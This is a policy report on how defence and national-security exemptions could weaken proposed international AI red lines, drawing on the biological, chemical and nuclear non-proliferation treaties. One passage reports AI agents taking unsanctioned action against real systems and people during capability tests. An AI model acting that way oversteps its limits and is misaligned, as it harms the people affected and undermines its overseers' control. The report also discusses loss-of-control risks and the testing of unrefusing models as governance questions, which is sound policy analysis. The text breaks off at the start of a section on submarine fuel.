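# Defence and national-security exemptions from international AI red lines

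## What AI red lines would prohibit, and the forms an exemption can take

An AI red line is an agreement between states to prohibit an AI use or behaviour they consider too dangerous to allow. The usual candidates are AI that helps to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, AI that carries out large cyberattacks, weapons that kill without human control, and AI systems that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down (known as loss of control). No binding international agreement yet contains these bans, but scientists and campaigners have drafted them and some governments have begun to take an interest. Those governments also run armies, weapons laboratories and intelligence services, and may want the bans not to cover some of that work. An exemption is any wording or practice that leaves defence or national-security activity outside a ban.

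### The proposed lines

Later proposals build on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of the second meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS brings together scientists from China and the West. The research group FAR.AI, whose Safe AI Forum hosted the meeting, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part. It also reports that on the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically.

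Eighteen months later, two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state or ministers. It asks governments to agree on verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines but endorses no particular one, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

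| Domain | IDAIS, Beijing, 2024 | Examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | AI must not make it substantially easier for "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological and chemical weapons conventions | No deployment of AI that facilitates the development of such weapons |
| Cyberattack | AI must not be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own | No uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
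| Autonomous weapons | No line | No killing without meaningful human control; no handing of nuclear launch authority to AI |
| Loss of control | No self-copying or self-improvement without human approval and help; no undue gain in power; no misleading of designers or regulators about any of these dangers | No self-replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation; no system that people cannot switch off at once if they lose control of it |

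An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. "Meaningful human control" is the disputed standard that a person must understand, decide on and answer for a use of force.

Advocates divide red lines into bans on uses and bans on behaviours, which require different kinds of exemption. A ban on a use limits what people may do with a system. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that a ban on a behaviour requires developers to build the system so that it never crosses the line, even on explicit instruction. To exempt an army from a ban on a use, negotiators need only write that the ban does not apply to armies. An exemption from a ban on a behaviour requires someone to build a second version of the system with the refusals removed, and then guard it.

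Most national prohibitions so far concern uses of AI, the kind that is easier to exempt from. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) counted 127 prohibitions in the laws, guidance and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Of these, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Only one deals with CBRN weapons, and none with offensive cyber capability. The count excludes autonomous weapons, and they note that national-security and defence law, which they did not study, may contain further rules.

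### Governments as signatories and as owners of weapons

The campaign's FAQ defines red lines as prohibitions on things "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Read literally, this leaves no room for a military exemption, and the lines on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons apply directly to armed forces. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and states own the largest weapons programmes. The FAQ notes that governments declared and destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, all of which would have been left in place if the ban had exempted armies.

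The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also cites the landmine ban and the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons as proof that middle powers can conclude a treaty without the largest military powers. These precedents show that such treaties are possible, but they are less reassuring for AI, because developers in the United States and China build most of the most capable ("frontier") models. A ban with no exemptions can therefore also have little effect if the states that matter most decline to join.

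People close to the campaign for red lines expect national security to be used to weaken them. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed-door meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a recurring conference on AI and the rule of law. It lists "National Security Exemptions" among the obstacles to red lines on loss of control. Participants thought governments and AI companies were likely to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight is enough, on the ground that winning the AI race against adversaries such as China is in everyone's interest. Their concern was mainly that those bound by the rule would interpret "oversight" leniently, rather than that a treaty clause would exempt them. Participants also said that states may resist limits because offensive chemical, biological,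 radiological and nuclear capabilities have strategic value, and warned that exemptions can be added later, when each country writes an international framework into its own law.

This worry is a forecast by informed people, made before any government had put forward a demand. It is hard to weigh because The Future Society co-runs the campaign, the session followed a rule of non-attribution, and the summary does not state how many of the 76 shared the worry.

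However, governments have already separated military from civilian AI at the UN. The campaign hopes that two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, will help define the red lines. The resolution that created them in August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, limits both to "the non-military domain". An earlier resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes civilian AI. Because the panel is limited to non-military AI, it could hardly write a scientific brief on autonomous weapons or nuclear launch, although both are among the campaign's examples.

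Military AI has its own forums. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) records that talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York in 2025 and that the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. A general-purpose model that one company sells to both hospitals and an air force is harder to place, because it belongs wholly to neither the civilian nor the military track. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses was blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, he was still asking for common baselines for frontier systems.

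Political support for red lines grew during 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international lines in September. Later that month, 22 states adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human direction and control, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France, which all have nuclear weapons, did not sign, so the declaration is little evidence of what the states with the most to exempt would accept.

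### Six forms of exemption

Drafters can state an exemption openly in one sentence or make it less visible by putting it in a definition. Most exemptions take one of six forms, and a hypothetical case shows how much they differ. Suppose a ban reads: *No one may build or use an AI system that gives substantial help in making a biological weapon.* A military laboratory wants to train a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses to predict which mutations would let a virus evade the vaccines that soldiers now receive. The laboratory would use the predictions to develop a better vaccine, but an attacker could use them to choose which virus to make, so the work is dual-use. Without an exemption, the laboratory would probably have to give it up.

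The bluntest redraft is a **scope exclusion**, which adds the sentence "This agreement does not apply to defence or national security." The EU's AI Act and the UN resolution on the panel and the Dialogue also exclude a whole field. The laboratory could then train its vaccine model and also ask it for the deadliest strain it can devise, without having to account to anyone for either. The Biological Weapons Convention would still forbid the weapon, but the AI agreement would put no limit on the model.

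Under a **purpose test**, the same activity is lawful or unlawful depending on what it is for. The ban would end with the words *except for protective purposes*, meaning work on defence against a weapon, such as vaccines, detectors and masks. The laboratory could build its model but could not lawfully use it to design weapons. The case for this wording is strong, because without it the ban would cover the people who make the vaccines. But the model file is identical either way. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, runs into the same problem in defining advice on weapons of mass destruction, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. An inspector would have to look beyond the model, for example at who receives its results and whether the laboratory also owns equipment for spreading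 an agent through the air.

**Allowance by quantity or facility.** *Each state may run one such system, at one site that it has declared to inspectors.* The laboratory at that site may do what it likes with the model inside the building, but no other laboratory in the country may run such a system. Inspectors can check compliance by counting systems and sites, without having to judge anyone's intentions. This works better for chemicals than for software, because a tonne of nerve agent is hard to move unseen, while a copy of a model fits on a disk. The rule would therefore have to cover copies and access to computers as well as buildings.

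A red line can exempt military work through a **narrow definition of what it bans**. This kind of exemption is easy to miss because the text need not mention the military. For example, if the text defines "substantial help" as complete instructions that an AI system produces with no human taking part, the laboratory could let the model choose the mutations and leave a scientist to fill in the last step at the bench. The campaign's example on weapons of mass destruction bans the *deployment* of dangerous systems, while its line on self-replication bans development too. A laboratory that trains a model and keeps it on its own machines could argue that it has deployed nothing. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants Washington and Beijing to share one definition of "meaningful human control",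 so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

**A red line can ban only some actors**, as in *No AI system may help malicious actors to make a biological weapon.* No government regards its own laboratory as malicious, so the laboratory can continue its work, and a supplier may sell it a model without the usual refusals. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a ban of this type, since it recognises five nuclear-weapon states and prohibits all other members from having nuclear weapons. The Beijing statement avoids this exemption by referring to "actors" without an adjective. Three later texts leave room for exemptions, even though advocates of red lines wrote them. The CBRN line in the London summary covers help to "malicious actors", although its introduction mentions concerns about "both state and non-state actors". The essay on the OECD site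 first has AI refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, then says that it will never give detailed help to an "unauthorised user", which suggests that some users are authorised. The World Economic Forum piece calls for red lines to apply consistently across contexts, yet its line against physical attacks on humans leaves a possible exception for "regulated military applications". It presents its lines for discussion and does not advocate them as law.

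A **withdrawal clause** leaves the ban whole but adds an article that lets a state leave on three months' notice if it judges its supreme interests to be at risk. Three months is a common period in weapons treaties. The laboratory may not build the model until the notice period ends, but it may keep the virus data, staff and computers together and start the next morning. It might then need only weeks to build the model, whereas a state that leaves a nuclear treaty may still have years of building ahead of it.

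### When an exemption hollows out a ban

No treaty specifies when an exemption leaves a rule with no real effect. The three signs below are this report's own criteria, and each is a matter of degree.

One sign that an exemption would undermine a red line is that the exempt actors are the main source of the harm. If the danger is an amateur who makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, a ban that exempts military laboratories would still prevent most of the harm. This was the main CBRN danger that the London participants discussed, and they wanted to keep weapons science from turning into "living room technologies". A military exemption would weaken a ban on autonomous weapons much more, because armies are the most likely to buy and use them. Chemical stockpiles were a similar case.

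Another concern is that inspectors cannot tell exempt work from banned work. The London participants saw this problem in military systems that keep a human in the loop, where an outsider can hardly know whether the human weighs a decision or merely approves it. Existing rules give inspectors little guidance. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 56 per cent do not specify who would notice a breach, and 27 of the 39 absolute bans name no means of detection. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to show domestic authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as the Beijing ones, and for an international body to set verification standards over time. If the developer is a defence laboratory, the state would at first be inspecting itself, which makes it even harder for other parties to verify that it is keeping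 an agreement.

The last sign is that exempt capabilities spread beyond the exempt users. Thieves can copy a model, a contractor can reuse it, and an autonomous system may escape on its own. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. A defence exemption would protect this kind of testing. Inspectors could watch the imagined laboratory's one declared site, but that would be useless once someone had stolen a copy of the model.

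## Biological and chemical weapons treaties: the defensive work they permit

Governments have run defensive laboratories under weapons bans for half a century. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 each ban a whole class of weapons for every member, including its armed forces, but allow work on protection against them. Both therefore depend on a purpose test, which judges work by what it is for. The chemical treaty adds quantity limits, declarations and inspections. The biological treaty has almost no such checks, so comparing the two gives a fair idea of how well a purpose test works on its own.

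### The biological convention: a purpose test without numbers

The biological convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*. In Article I, paragraph 1, members promise "never in any circumstances" to make or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that they cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Paragraph 2 extends the ban to weapons and delivery equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

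Paragraph 1 has good reason to use a definition by purpose because, as Tucker explains in *Biological Threat Assessment*, such a definition covers whatever organisms biologists learn to make later. The drawback is that Article I sets no numerical limit, so although a vaccine laboratory needs some anthrax, nobody can tell from the treaty whether it needs ten vials or ten thousand.

The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectorate to check what its members hold. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements, describes a system of voluntary information-sharing with no formal process for inspection. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia complained in 2022, alleging that American-backed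 laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories did public-health work, and the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an inquiry.

The worst known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention owed little to its exemption for protective work. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly kept developing biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme, which the treaty's own procedures had failed to detect. Soviet officials denied that the programme existed and used civilian institutes to hide much of it, rather than defending it as protective. Removing the word "protective" from Article I would not have stopped them, because the programme was illegal under any reading and nobody was checking compliance.

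### Three American projects

The difficult cases arise when a government admits to the work and calls it defence. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* disclosed three secret American projects, all begun under President Clinton.

In Project Clear Vision, the contractor Battelle built a small bomb to a Soviet design for the CIA, filled it with harmless stand-in bacteria and tested how it scattered them. Intelligence officials said the bomb lacked a fuse. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency bought equipment on the open market and assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert to find out whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. Under Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997, and see whether the American vaccine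 still worked against it.

Accounts conflict on how far Project Jefferson got. In a legal study, *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Enemark writes that the project had reproduced the strain. On the day of the disclosure, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke said that nobody in the United States had made it, that legal reviews were continuing and that the department planned to proceed (U.S. Department of Defense, *News Briefing*, 2001). Enemark also warns that the public detail on all three projects appears to come from the same three journalists. Clarke's answers confirm that the projects existed but add little about what happened inside them.

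Officials insisted that all the work was lawful because its purpose was defensive. Enemark checks that claim against the wording of Article I, and it holds up much better for Jefferson than for Clear Vision. Jefferson falls under paragraph 1, which contains the purpose test. The plan was to make a gram or less of a strain that others had already made, to test a vaccine. Enemark thinks this is more fairly read as protective, although he leaves room for doubt about any military-linked effort to defeat a vaccine.

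Clear Vision falls under paragraph 2, which has no exception for protective purposes. Its key word is "designed", which Enemark argues refers to how engineers built the object, not what its present owner intends to do with it. James Leonard, who led the original American negotiating team, supports this reading. He has said that the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defensive purposes, since any country could then have built all the parts of a weapon and called them defence. Before the tests, some US government lawyers had argued that the bomblet was lawful as long as nobody intended to attack with it. Others replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb", and on the text alone they had the better argument.

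Bacchus is somewhere between the two. The bacteria were harmless and the amount was small, which helps the case that the project was legal under paragraph 1. But under paragraph 2, a critic could say that the agency had assembled everything needed for a weapon except the germ. Enemark calls the project's legality questionable at best.

American officials may have believed in good faith that Clear Vision was legal, because the domestic statute differs from the treaty. Congress made biological weapons a crime in 1990, but the law exempts delivery systems held for "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes". The treaty applies that exemption only to germs and toxins. The United States therefore widened an exemption while writing an international ban into its own law, which is what participants at the Athens Roundtable feared could happen with AI.

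### Is it defence to build a threat in order to study it?

The case for recreating a dangerous strain for defensive research is strongest where the threat already exists. Clarke said the Pentagon had been asking Russia for a sample of the modified strain since 1997 and had not received it. A Russian institute applied for an export licence only in August 2001. Without the strain, American doctors could not tell whether the vaccine they were giving soldiers would work against it. A ban on recreating it would have left the soldiers exposed and done nothing about the original, which was in a Russian laboratory. Petro and Carus (2005), in *Biological threat characterization research*, defend such work more generally as a critical part of national biodefence and argue that threat assessments should help policymakers decide which countermeasures to fund first.

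Critics included Russian officials, although Russia had made the strain. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) quotes Alexander Gorbovsky of Russia's Munitions Agency, who accepted that states may develop vaccines but said that developing a new strain of anthrax would violate the ban. Russia's own published research would be hard to defend by that standard.

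Tucker's objections are more substantial. He doubts defenders can guess which weapons an enemy will invent, since they tend to assume the enemy will approach a technical problem as they would. He also thinks defensive work frightens other states, which cannot see intentions and so react to capabilities. They may start similar programmes, which can drift from defence into offence. He also points out that an insider can carry a culture out of a laboratory in a small plastic vial.

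The risk from insiders now looks more serious than it did when Tucker wrote in 2004. Five Americans had died after someone posted anthrax spores in the autumn of 2001. The culprit was still unknown, though Tucker suspected someone with experience in biodefence. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, whose work the treaty permits. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the spores came from.

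His argument about other states' fears is plausible but harder to confirm. Washington judged its rivals by a stricter standard than it applied to itself. Enemark notes that the State Department's 2005 case against China cited published military research on how bacteria behave in the air, while an American centre was planning similar studies. Tucker adds that if Iran had secretly run the three projects, the United States would almost certainly have accused it of a violation. But Brugger, in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that few governments said much about the disclosures at the time. None of these sources identifies a country that began a weapons programme because of the disclosures.

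American practice moved towards more threat assessment as the government's view of what defence requires changed, although the convention's text did not. Two White House memoranda had set the earlier limits. Henry Kissinger's, in 1969, permitted research into offensive aspects of germs where this was necessary to work out a defence. Brent Scowcroft's, in 1975, authorised studies of vulnerability but did not expressly permit the creation of new pathogens. As late as 1989, the commander of the Army's main biodefence institute told the Senate that the convention prohibited research to make germs more virulent or easier to spread. By 2004 the government was planning a new centre for biodefence analysis, known as NBACC, with a unit for studying threats. A slide presentation that year listed its tasks, from acquiring and modifying pathogens to packaging and dispersing them, and *U.S. Threat Assessment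 Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019) records that all the work was originally to be classified. Enemark observes that an offensive programme would have used the same list.

Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the homeland security department's threat-analysis programme, said that the centre would enhance germs only if it had validated information that somebody else might already have done so, and not for "what-if" studies. Jefferson would have met that condition. The limit is usable, but the validated information may be an intelligence report that no other country sees.

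### The inspection protocol that the United States rejected

Members of the biological convention spent years trying to add inspections to it. In April 2001 Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian chairman of the talks, proposed a compromise text. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, it would have required states to declare the biodefence and biotechnology sites most easily turned to weapons work. It also provided for visits to randomly chosen sites among those declared, and for consultations to resolve doubts about a declaration. The exemption for protective work would have remained, but states would have had to show others more of what they did under it.

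The United States rejected the text that summer, weeks before the press revealed the three projects. At the briefing, a reporter asked Clarke whether a wish to keep the projects confidential had played any part. "Absolutely not," she replied. In the same answer, she listed among the protocol's faults the information it would reveal about American biodefence, and a moment later she said that it "would make it very hard to do biodefense". The reason she gave seems close to the one she denied. Tucker lists concern for classified threat research among the reasons for the rejection. The US government also feared that the protocol would expose its drug companies' commercial secrets, which is the reason Wasil and colleagues give.

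This episode bears on what states would demand of an AI red line. The United States already had its exemption, and it wanted secrecy as well. Either demand might be tolerable alone, but together they meant that other members had to trust the American account of the work, which was incomplete. The United States had left the three projects out of the annual declarations that members have exchanged since 1986 to build confidence. Tucker proposed that it declare every project, including classified ones, while withholding technical details that would help an attacker. This would have revealed much less than the protocol. He also suggested doing some of the threat assessments jointly with allies.

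Members returned to verification only in December 2022, when they set up a working group with compliance and verification on its agenda. The group ended its December 2024 session without agreement. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention and pioneer an AI system to verify it. Such a system could perhaps search declarations, scientific papers and trade records for signs of a hidden programme. But it could not reveal what happens inside a classified laboratory that submits no data, so it would not resolve the disagreement of 2001.

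### The chemical convention: the same test with numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from a similar idea. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit, and holds it in types and amounts that fit the purpose. Article II(9) lists the permitted purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful ends;
- protective purposes, meaning those "directly related to protection against toxic chemicals and to protection against chemical weapons";
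- military uses that do not depend on the chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The negotiators supplemented this list with numerical limits for the most dangerous chemicals. Without those limits, the list would allow as much argument about intentions as the biological treaty does. The chemicals are on Schedule 1, which covers known warfare agents and close relatives with few or no peaceful uses. States may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex sets how much of them each country may have and where it may make them.

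| Place of production | Permitted purpose | Limit | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One "single small-scale facility" per country | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective | The national ceiling of 1 tonne; no reaction vessel above 100 litres | Declarations, inspections and monitoring instruments |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg a year | Declarations and inspections |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Declarations and inspections |
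| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical, never protective | Under 100 g a year each | None required |

A country may never hold more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, and it may not acquire more than one tonne in any year. Suppose a state starts January with 400 kg. It can make 600 kg before it reaches the limit on holdings. If its defence scientists then use 400 kg to test masks and detectors, it can make another 400 kg. It has now made a full tonne and must stop for the year, even if the scientists use up the remaining stock in November. Anything made at the protective facility counts towards both limits, though its 10 kg allowance is only one per cent of a tonne.

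These ceilings leave ample room for research but are far too low for a war. If all 193 members held the maximum, they would have 193 tonnes, about a quarter of one per cent of the 72,000 tonnes that governments declared and destroyed. A tonne could still kill a great many people, so the ceiling does not guarantee safety. But it lets inspectors identify a violation without having to judge a state's intentions. A state holding 1,100 kg has broken the treaty even if it sincerely wants the chemicals for testing masks.

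The last row of the table shows that a university chemist may make a few grams for medical research without telling anyone abroad, while a defence scientist making the same amount for protective purposes must do so at one of the two declared sites. The negotiators allowed defence work but set stricter oversight for it than for medicine, because armies were the most likely source of the weapons. Members must also report every year on their national protective programmes. The biological convention has no binding reporting rule like this.

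The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks the declarations and inspects the sites. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, including military bases, although the host may shield secrets unrelated to the treaty. No government has yet used this power, perhaps because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser. The power's value as a deterrent is therefore uncertain.

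The system has not prevented every violation. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, and members suspended some of its rights. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent that Britain and its allies traced to Russia, which had declared a year earlier that its stockpile was completely destroyed. Russia denied responsibility. Neither government claimed that its protective allowance covered these attacks, and no state is publicly known to have turned its declared tonne into a weapon. As in the Soviet biological case, the danger came from hidden work. The numerical limits still make it hard to pass off an arsenal as defence, whereas under the biological convention what counts as defence is mainly a matter of argument.

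### Law enforcement: the exemption without limits

The permission for law enforcement has none of these controls. Police forces wanted to keep tear gas, so the negotiators let them use it but banned its use in war. The treaty bars police from using Schedule 1 chemicals, but it does not define "law enforcement" or limit the quantity of other substances. States must declare which riot-control chemicals they hold, but not how much.

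On 23 October 2002, Chechen militants took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and wired the hall with explosives. Three days later, Russian forces pumped a powerful aerosol sedative into the building and stormed it. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the drug and the lack of prompt medical care.

Russia argued that the militants might otherwise have killed everyone. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2011 that the decision to use the drug did not in itself violate the right to life, but it found Russia at fault for planning the rescue and the medical response poorly. The chemical treaty raised a different issue, because nobody can give the correct dose through the air to a crowd of children, pensioners and gunmen, and a "sedative" used this way will kill some of the people it reaches. A state that prepares for such operations must also develop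 drugs, stocks and means of dispersal that an army could use, so the exemption that permitted this police operation also protected the beginnings of a military capability.

Members took nineteen years to narrow the clause. In December 2021 their annual conference decided that the aerosolised use of chemicals acting on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The vote was 85 to 10, with Russia and China among those against and 33 members abstaining. Abstentions do not count towards the required two-thirds majority, so the decision passed easily, although fewer than half of the treaty's 193 members voted for it. The conference interpreted the treaty without amending it, and a state that rejects the interpretation can still claim that Article II(9) allows what Russia did. The decision also does not cover other kinds of chemicals or other ways of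 using these ones.

Negotiators set limits and required inspections under the treaty's protective exemption from the start, and it has caused little trouble. They left the law-enforcement exemption vague, and a government stretched its meaning within six years of the treaty's entry into force.

### What an AI red line would inherit

The example ban in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers both AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that violates the two conventions. The reference to the conventions would carry over their exemptions, because a system used for work they allow does not violate them. A model that helps a defence laboratory to improve a vaccine would be lawful. On the Russian and Chinese reading, a model that helps an interior ministry to find a new sedative for use in sieges might be lawful too.

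Wording about helping to develop weapons would still allow defensive work, because both conventions define a weapon partly by its purpose. A gram of anthrax in a vaccine trial, for example, is not a weapon under Article I of the biological convention. Negotiators who wanted to exclude defence work would have to write a new definition, and governments would have good grounds to resist. Members have an express right under Article X of the chemical convention to research and develop means of protection, and a state that gave up this right for AI would be accepting a tighter rule on software than on nerve agents.

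The purpose test would thus carry over to AI unchanged, but the controls around it would not, since they apply to physical things. A defence laboratory could use a model to design a thousand poisons without making any, and the designs would not count towards its one-tonne ceiling. The biological convention has an additional gap because, as Enemark points out, Article I does not mention research. A government could say that designing a germ on a computer is research and that the ban applies only when someone begins to develop it.

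The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the report of a fifteen-member expert group that worked through 2025, describes a 2022 experiment in such design work. Researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model and obtained tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. They had begun the work for a conference organised by Switzerland's national institute for protection against such weapons. The predictions were far from a usable weapon, since someone would still have to make the chemicals. But the experiment was a threat assessment of the kind that Tucker criticised, done by computer and published.

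The expert group accepts that older monitoring methods, such as tracking purchases of chemicals and equipment, give only a partial picture if a chemist designs a molecule with an AI tool and orders it from a remote automated laboratory. The group suggests that software suppliers verify their users, screen requests and test models for dangerous abilities before release. It also recommends that the OPCW compile indicators of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests that this work could become a basis for red lines.

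These measures would help against a criminal who uses a commercial service. They would help much less against a defence ministry that runs its own model on its own computers, because the ministry would be both the supplier and the customer, and queries that would be unusual from other users would be part of its normal work.

### What defence laboratories would need

"CBRN defence" includes many uses of AI that no plausible red line would forbid. The OPCW's experts discuss software that identifies chemicals from sensor readings, simulations for training inspectors, and a system for processing declarations. None of these substantially helps someone make a weapon. A state that cited such examples to seek an exemption for all defensive AI would be asking for far more than it needed.

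Some defensive work does need permission, and the clearest example comes from the OPCW, which polices the ban on chemical weapons. The fourteenth recommendation of its report is that staff explore AI tools to map the chemicals related to known warfare agents. The tools could search for possible new ways of making such agents, especially from substances that no treaty controls, so that staff can recognise a threat before someone uses it. A commercial chatbot should refuse the same request from an ordinary user, but a red line that forbade AI systems to give this help under any circumstances would prevent the OPCW from following the recommendation. The OPCW's need is better evidence for a protective exemption than an army's assurance, because the OPCW has no weapons programme to shield.

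Governments that test AI models for weapons risks have a similar need. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, began assessing models from the AI company Anthropic in 2024. The two later built a filter meant to separate dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Anthropic could not have done this well alone, because information about which answers are dangerous is classified. To test a model thoroughly, officials may need weapons experts, secure storage for the results and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If a model did give useful help, publishing its exact answers would pass that help on.

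A ban on deployment alone would allow such testing, as long as officials did not count as users, but a ban on development might prohibit it. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately trained versions of its gpt-oss model to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology and cyberattack tasks. It planned to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and wanted to know what an attacker could do with them. Publication cannot be reversed, and the experiment let the company assess the risk beforehand. The modified versions did not reach its threshold for high risk, and OpenAI released the original.

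This resembled Bacchus in that the researchers built what they feared others might build, to see how well it worked. Ordinary testing of a finished model is more like Jefferson, since the model already exists. Parker's rule could separate the two by letting a government examine any existing model but requiring a specific reason to train a more dangerous one. OpenAI had such a reason, because anyone could have made the same modifications after the release. A defence laboratory that trained a weapons-design model out of general curiosity, and kept it, would have a much weaker case.

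Paragraph 2 of Article I offers a stricter approach. Negotiators could apply a purpose test to general scientific systems and ban outright any system designed for making weapons, whatever its owner intends. This would prevent a software equivalent of Clear Vision, but it would also forbid OpenAI's experiment. The boundary would also be harder to see than it is for a bomblet, which can be recognised by its appearance, because a few days of further training can turn a general biology model into a specialised one.

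The chemical treaty's rules on Schedule 1 seem the more useful guide. Negotiators could allow each state one declared site and a fixed number of modified models, and require it to record who used the models and to delete them afterwards. The duty to delete would be hard to enforce because a state cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a file, whereas it can destroy nerve agent in front of witnesses. Governments would also have to admit foreign inspectors to a building holding both a dangerous model and classified weapons data. In 2001 the United States would not accept visits even to its biodefence laboratories.

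## Nuclear submarine fuel: a military use outside routine inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets a country without nuclear weapons withdraw uranium from routine inspection to power a warship, even if the uranium is enriched enough for a bomb. No country has done this yet, but Australia and Brazil are negotiating the terms on which they would. Nuclear inspectors would have weaker rights over a submarine's fuel than inspectors under the chemical treaty have over an army's permitted nerve agent, whose production site they can visit.

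### A ban on explosives, with inspections for peaceful work

In Article II of the NPT, all members except the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. Article III requires them to accept safeguards only on their *peaceful* nuclear activities. These safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material into weapons. Article II allows these states to have submarine reactors, which are not explosive devices, and Article III does not require inspections of them because their use is military.

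Governments left this gap on purpose. *Reducing Risks from Naval Nuclear Fuel* (Lobner, Moore and colleagues, 2018) traces the resulting clause to Italy's interest in a nuclear-powered naval transport ship and the Netherlands' interest in attack submarines. Britain also worried that a ban on sharing naval reactor technology might stop the United States from supplying it. Stricter wording was available. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, some other IAEA agreements, which cover only particular reactors or shipments, forbid any military use of what they cover. The case for the looser rule was that a naval reactor is not a bomb, and that countries already giving up the bomb had some reason to resist giving up a means of propulsion that the five nuclear-weapon states would keep.

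The IAEA's model agreement for these countries, INFCIRC/153, dates from 1971. Its aim is "timely detection" of any diversion of significant amounts of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". It relies mainly on bookkeeping. The state divides its nuclear sites into areas and records what material enters and leaves each one. Inspectors then make their own measurements and report how much material they cannot account for. This method works only if inspectors can check all the material, and they cannot check uranium aboard a submarine on patrol.

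### Paragraph 14, step by step

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement sets out what happens when a state wants to use uranium in this way:

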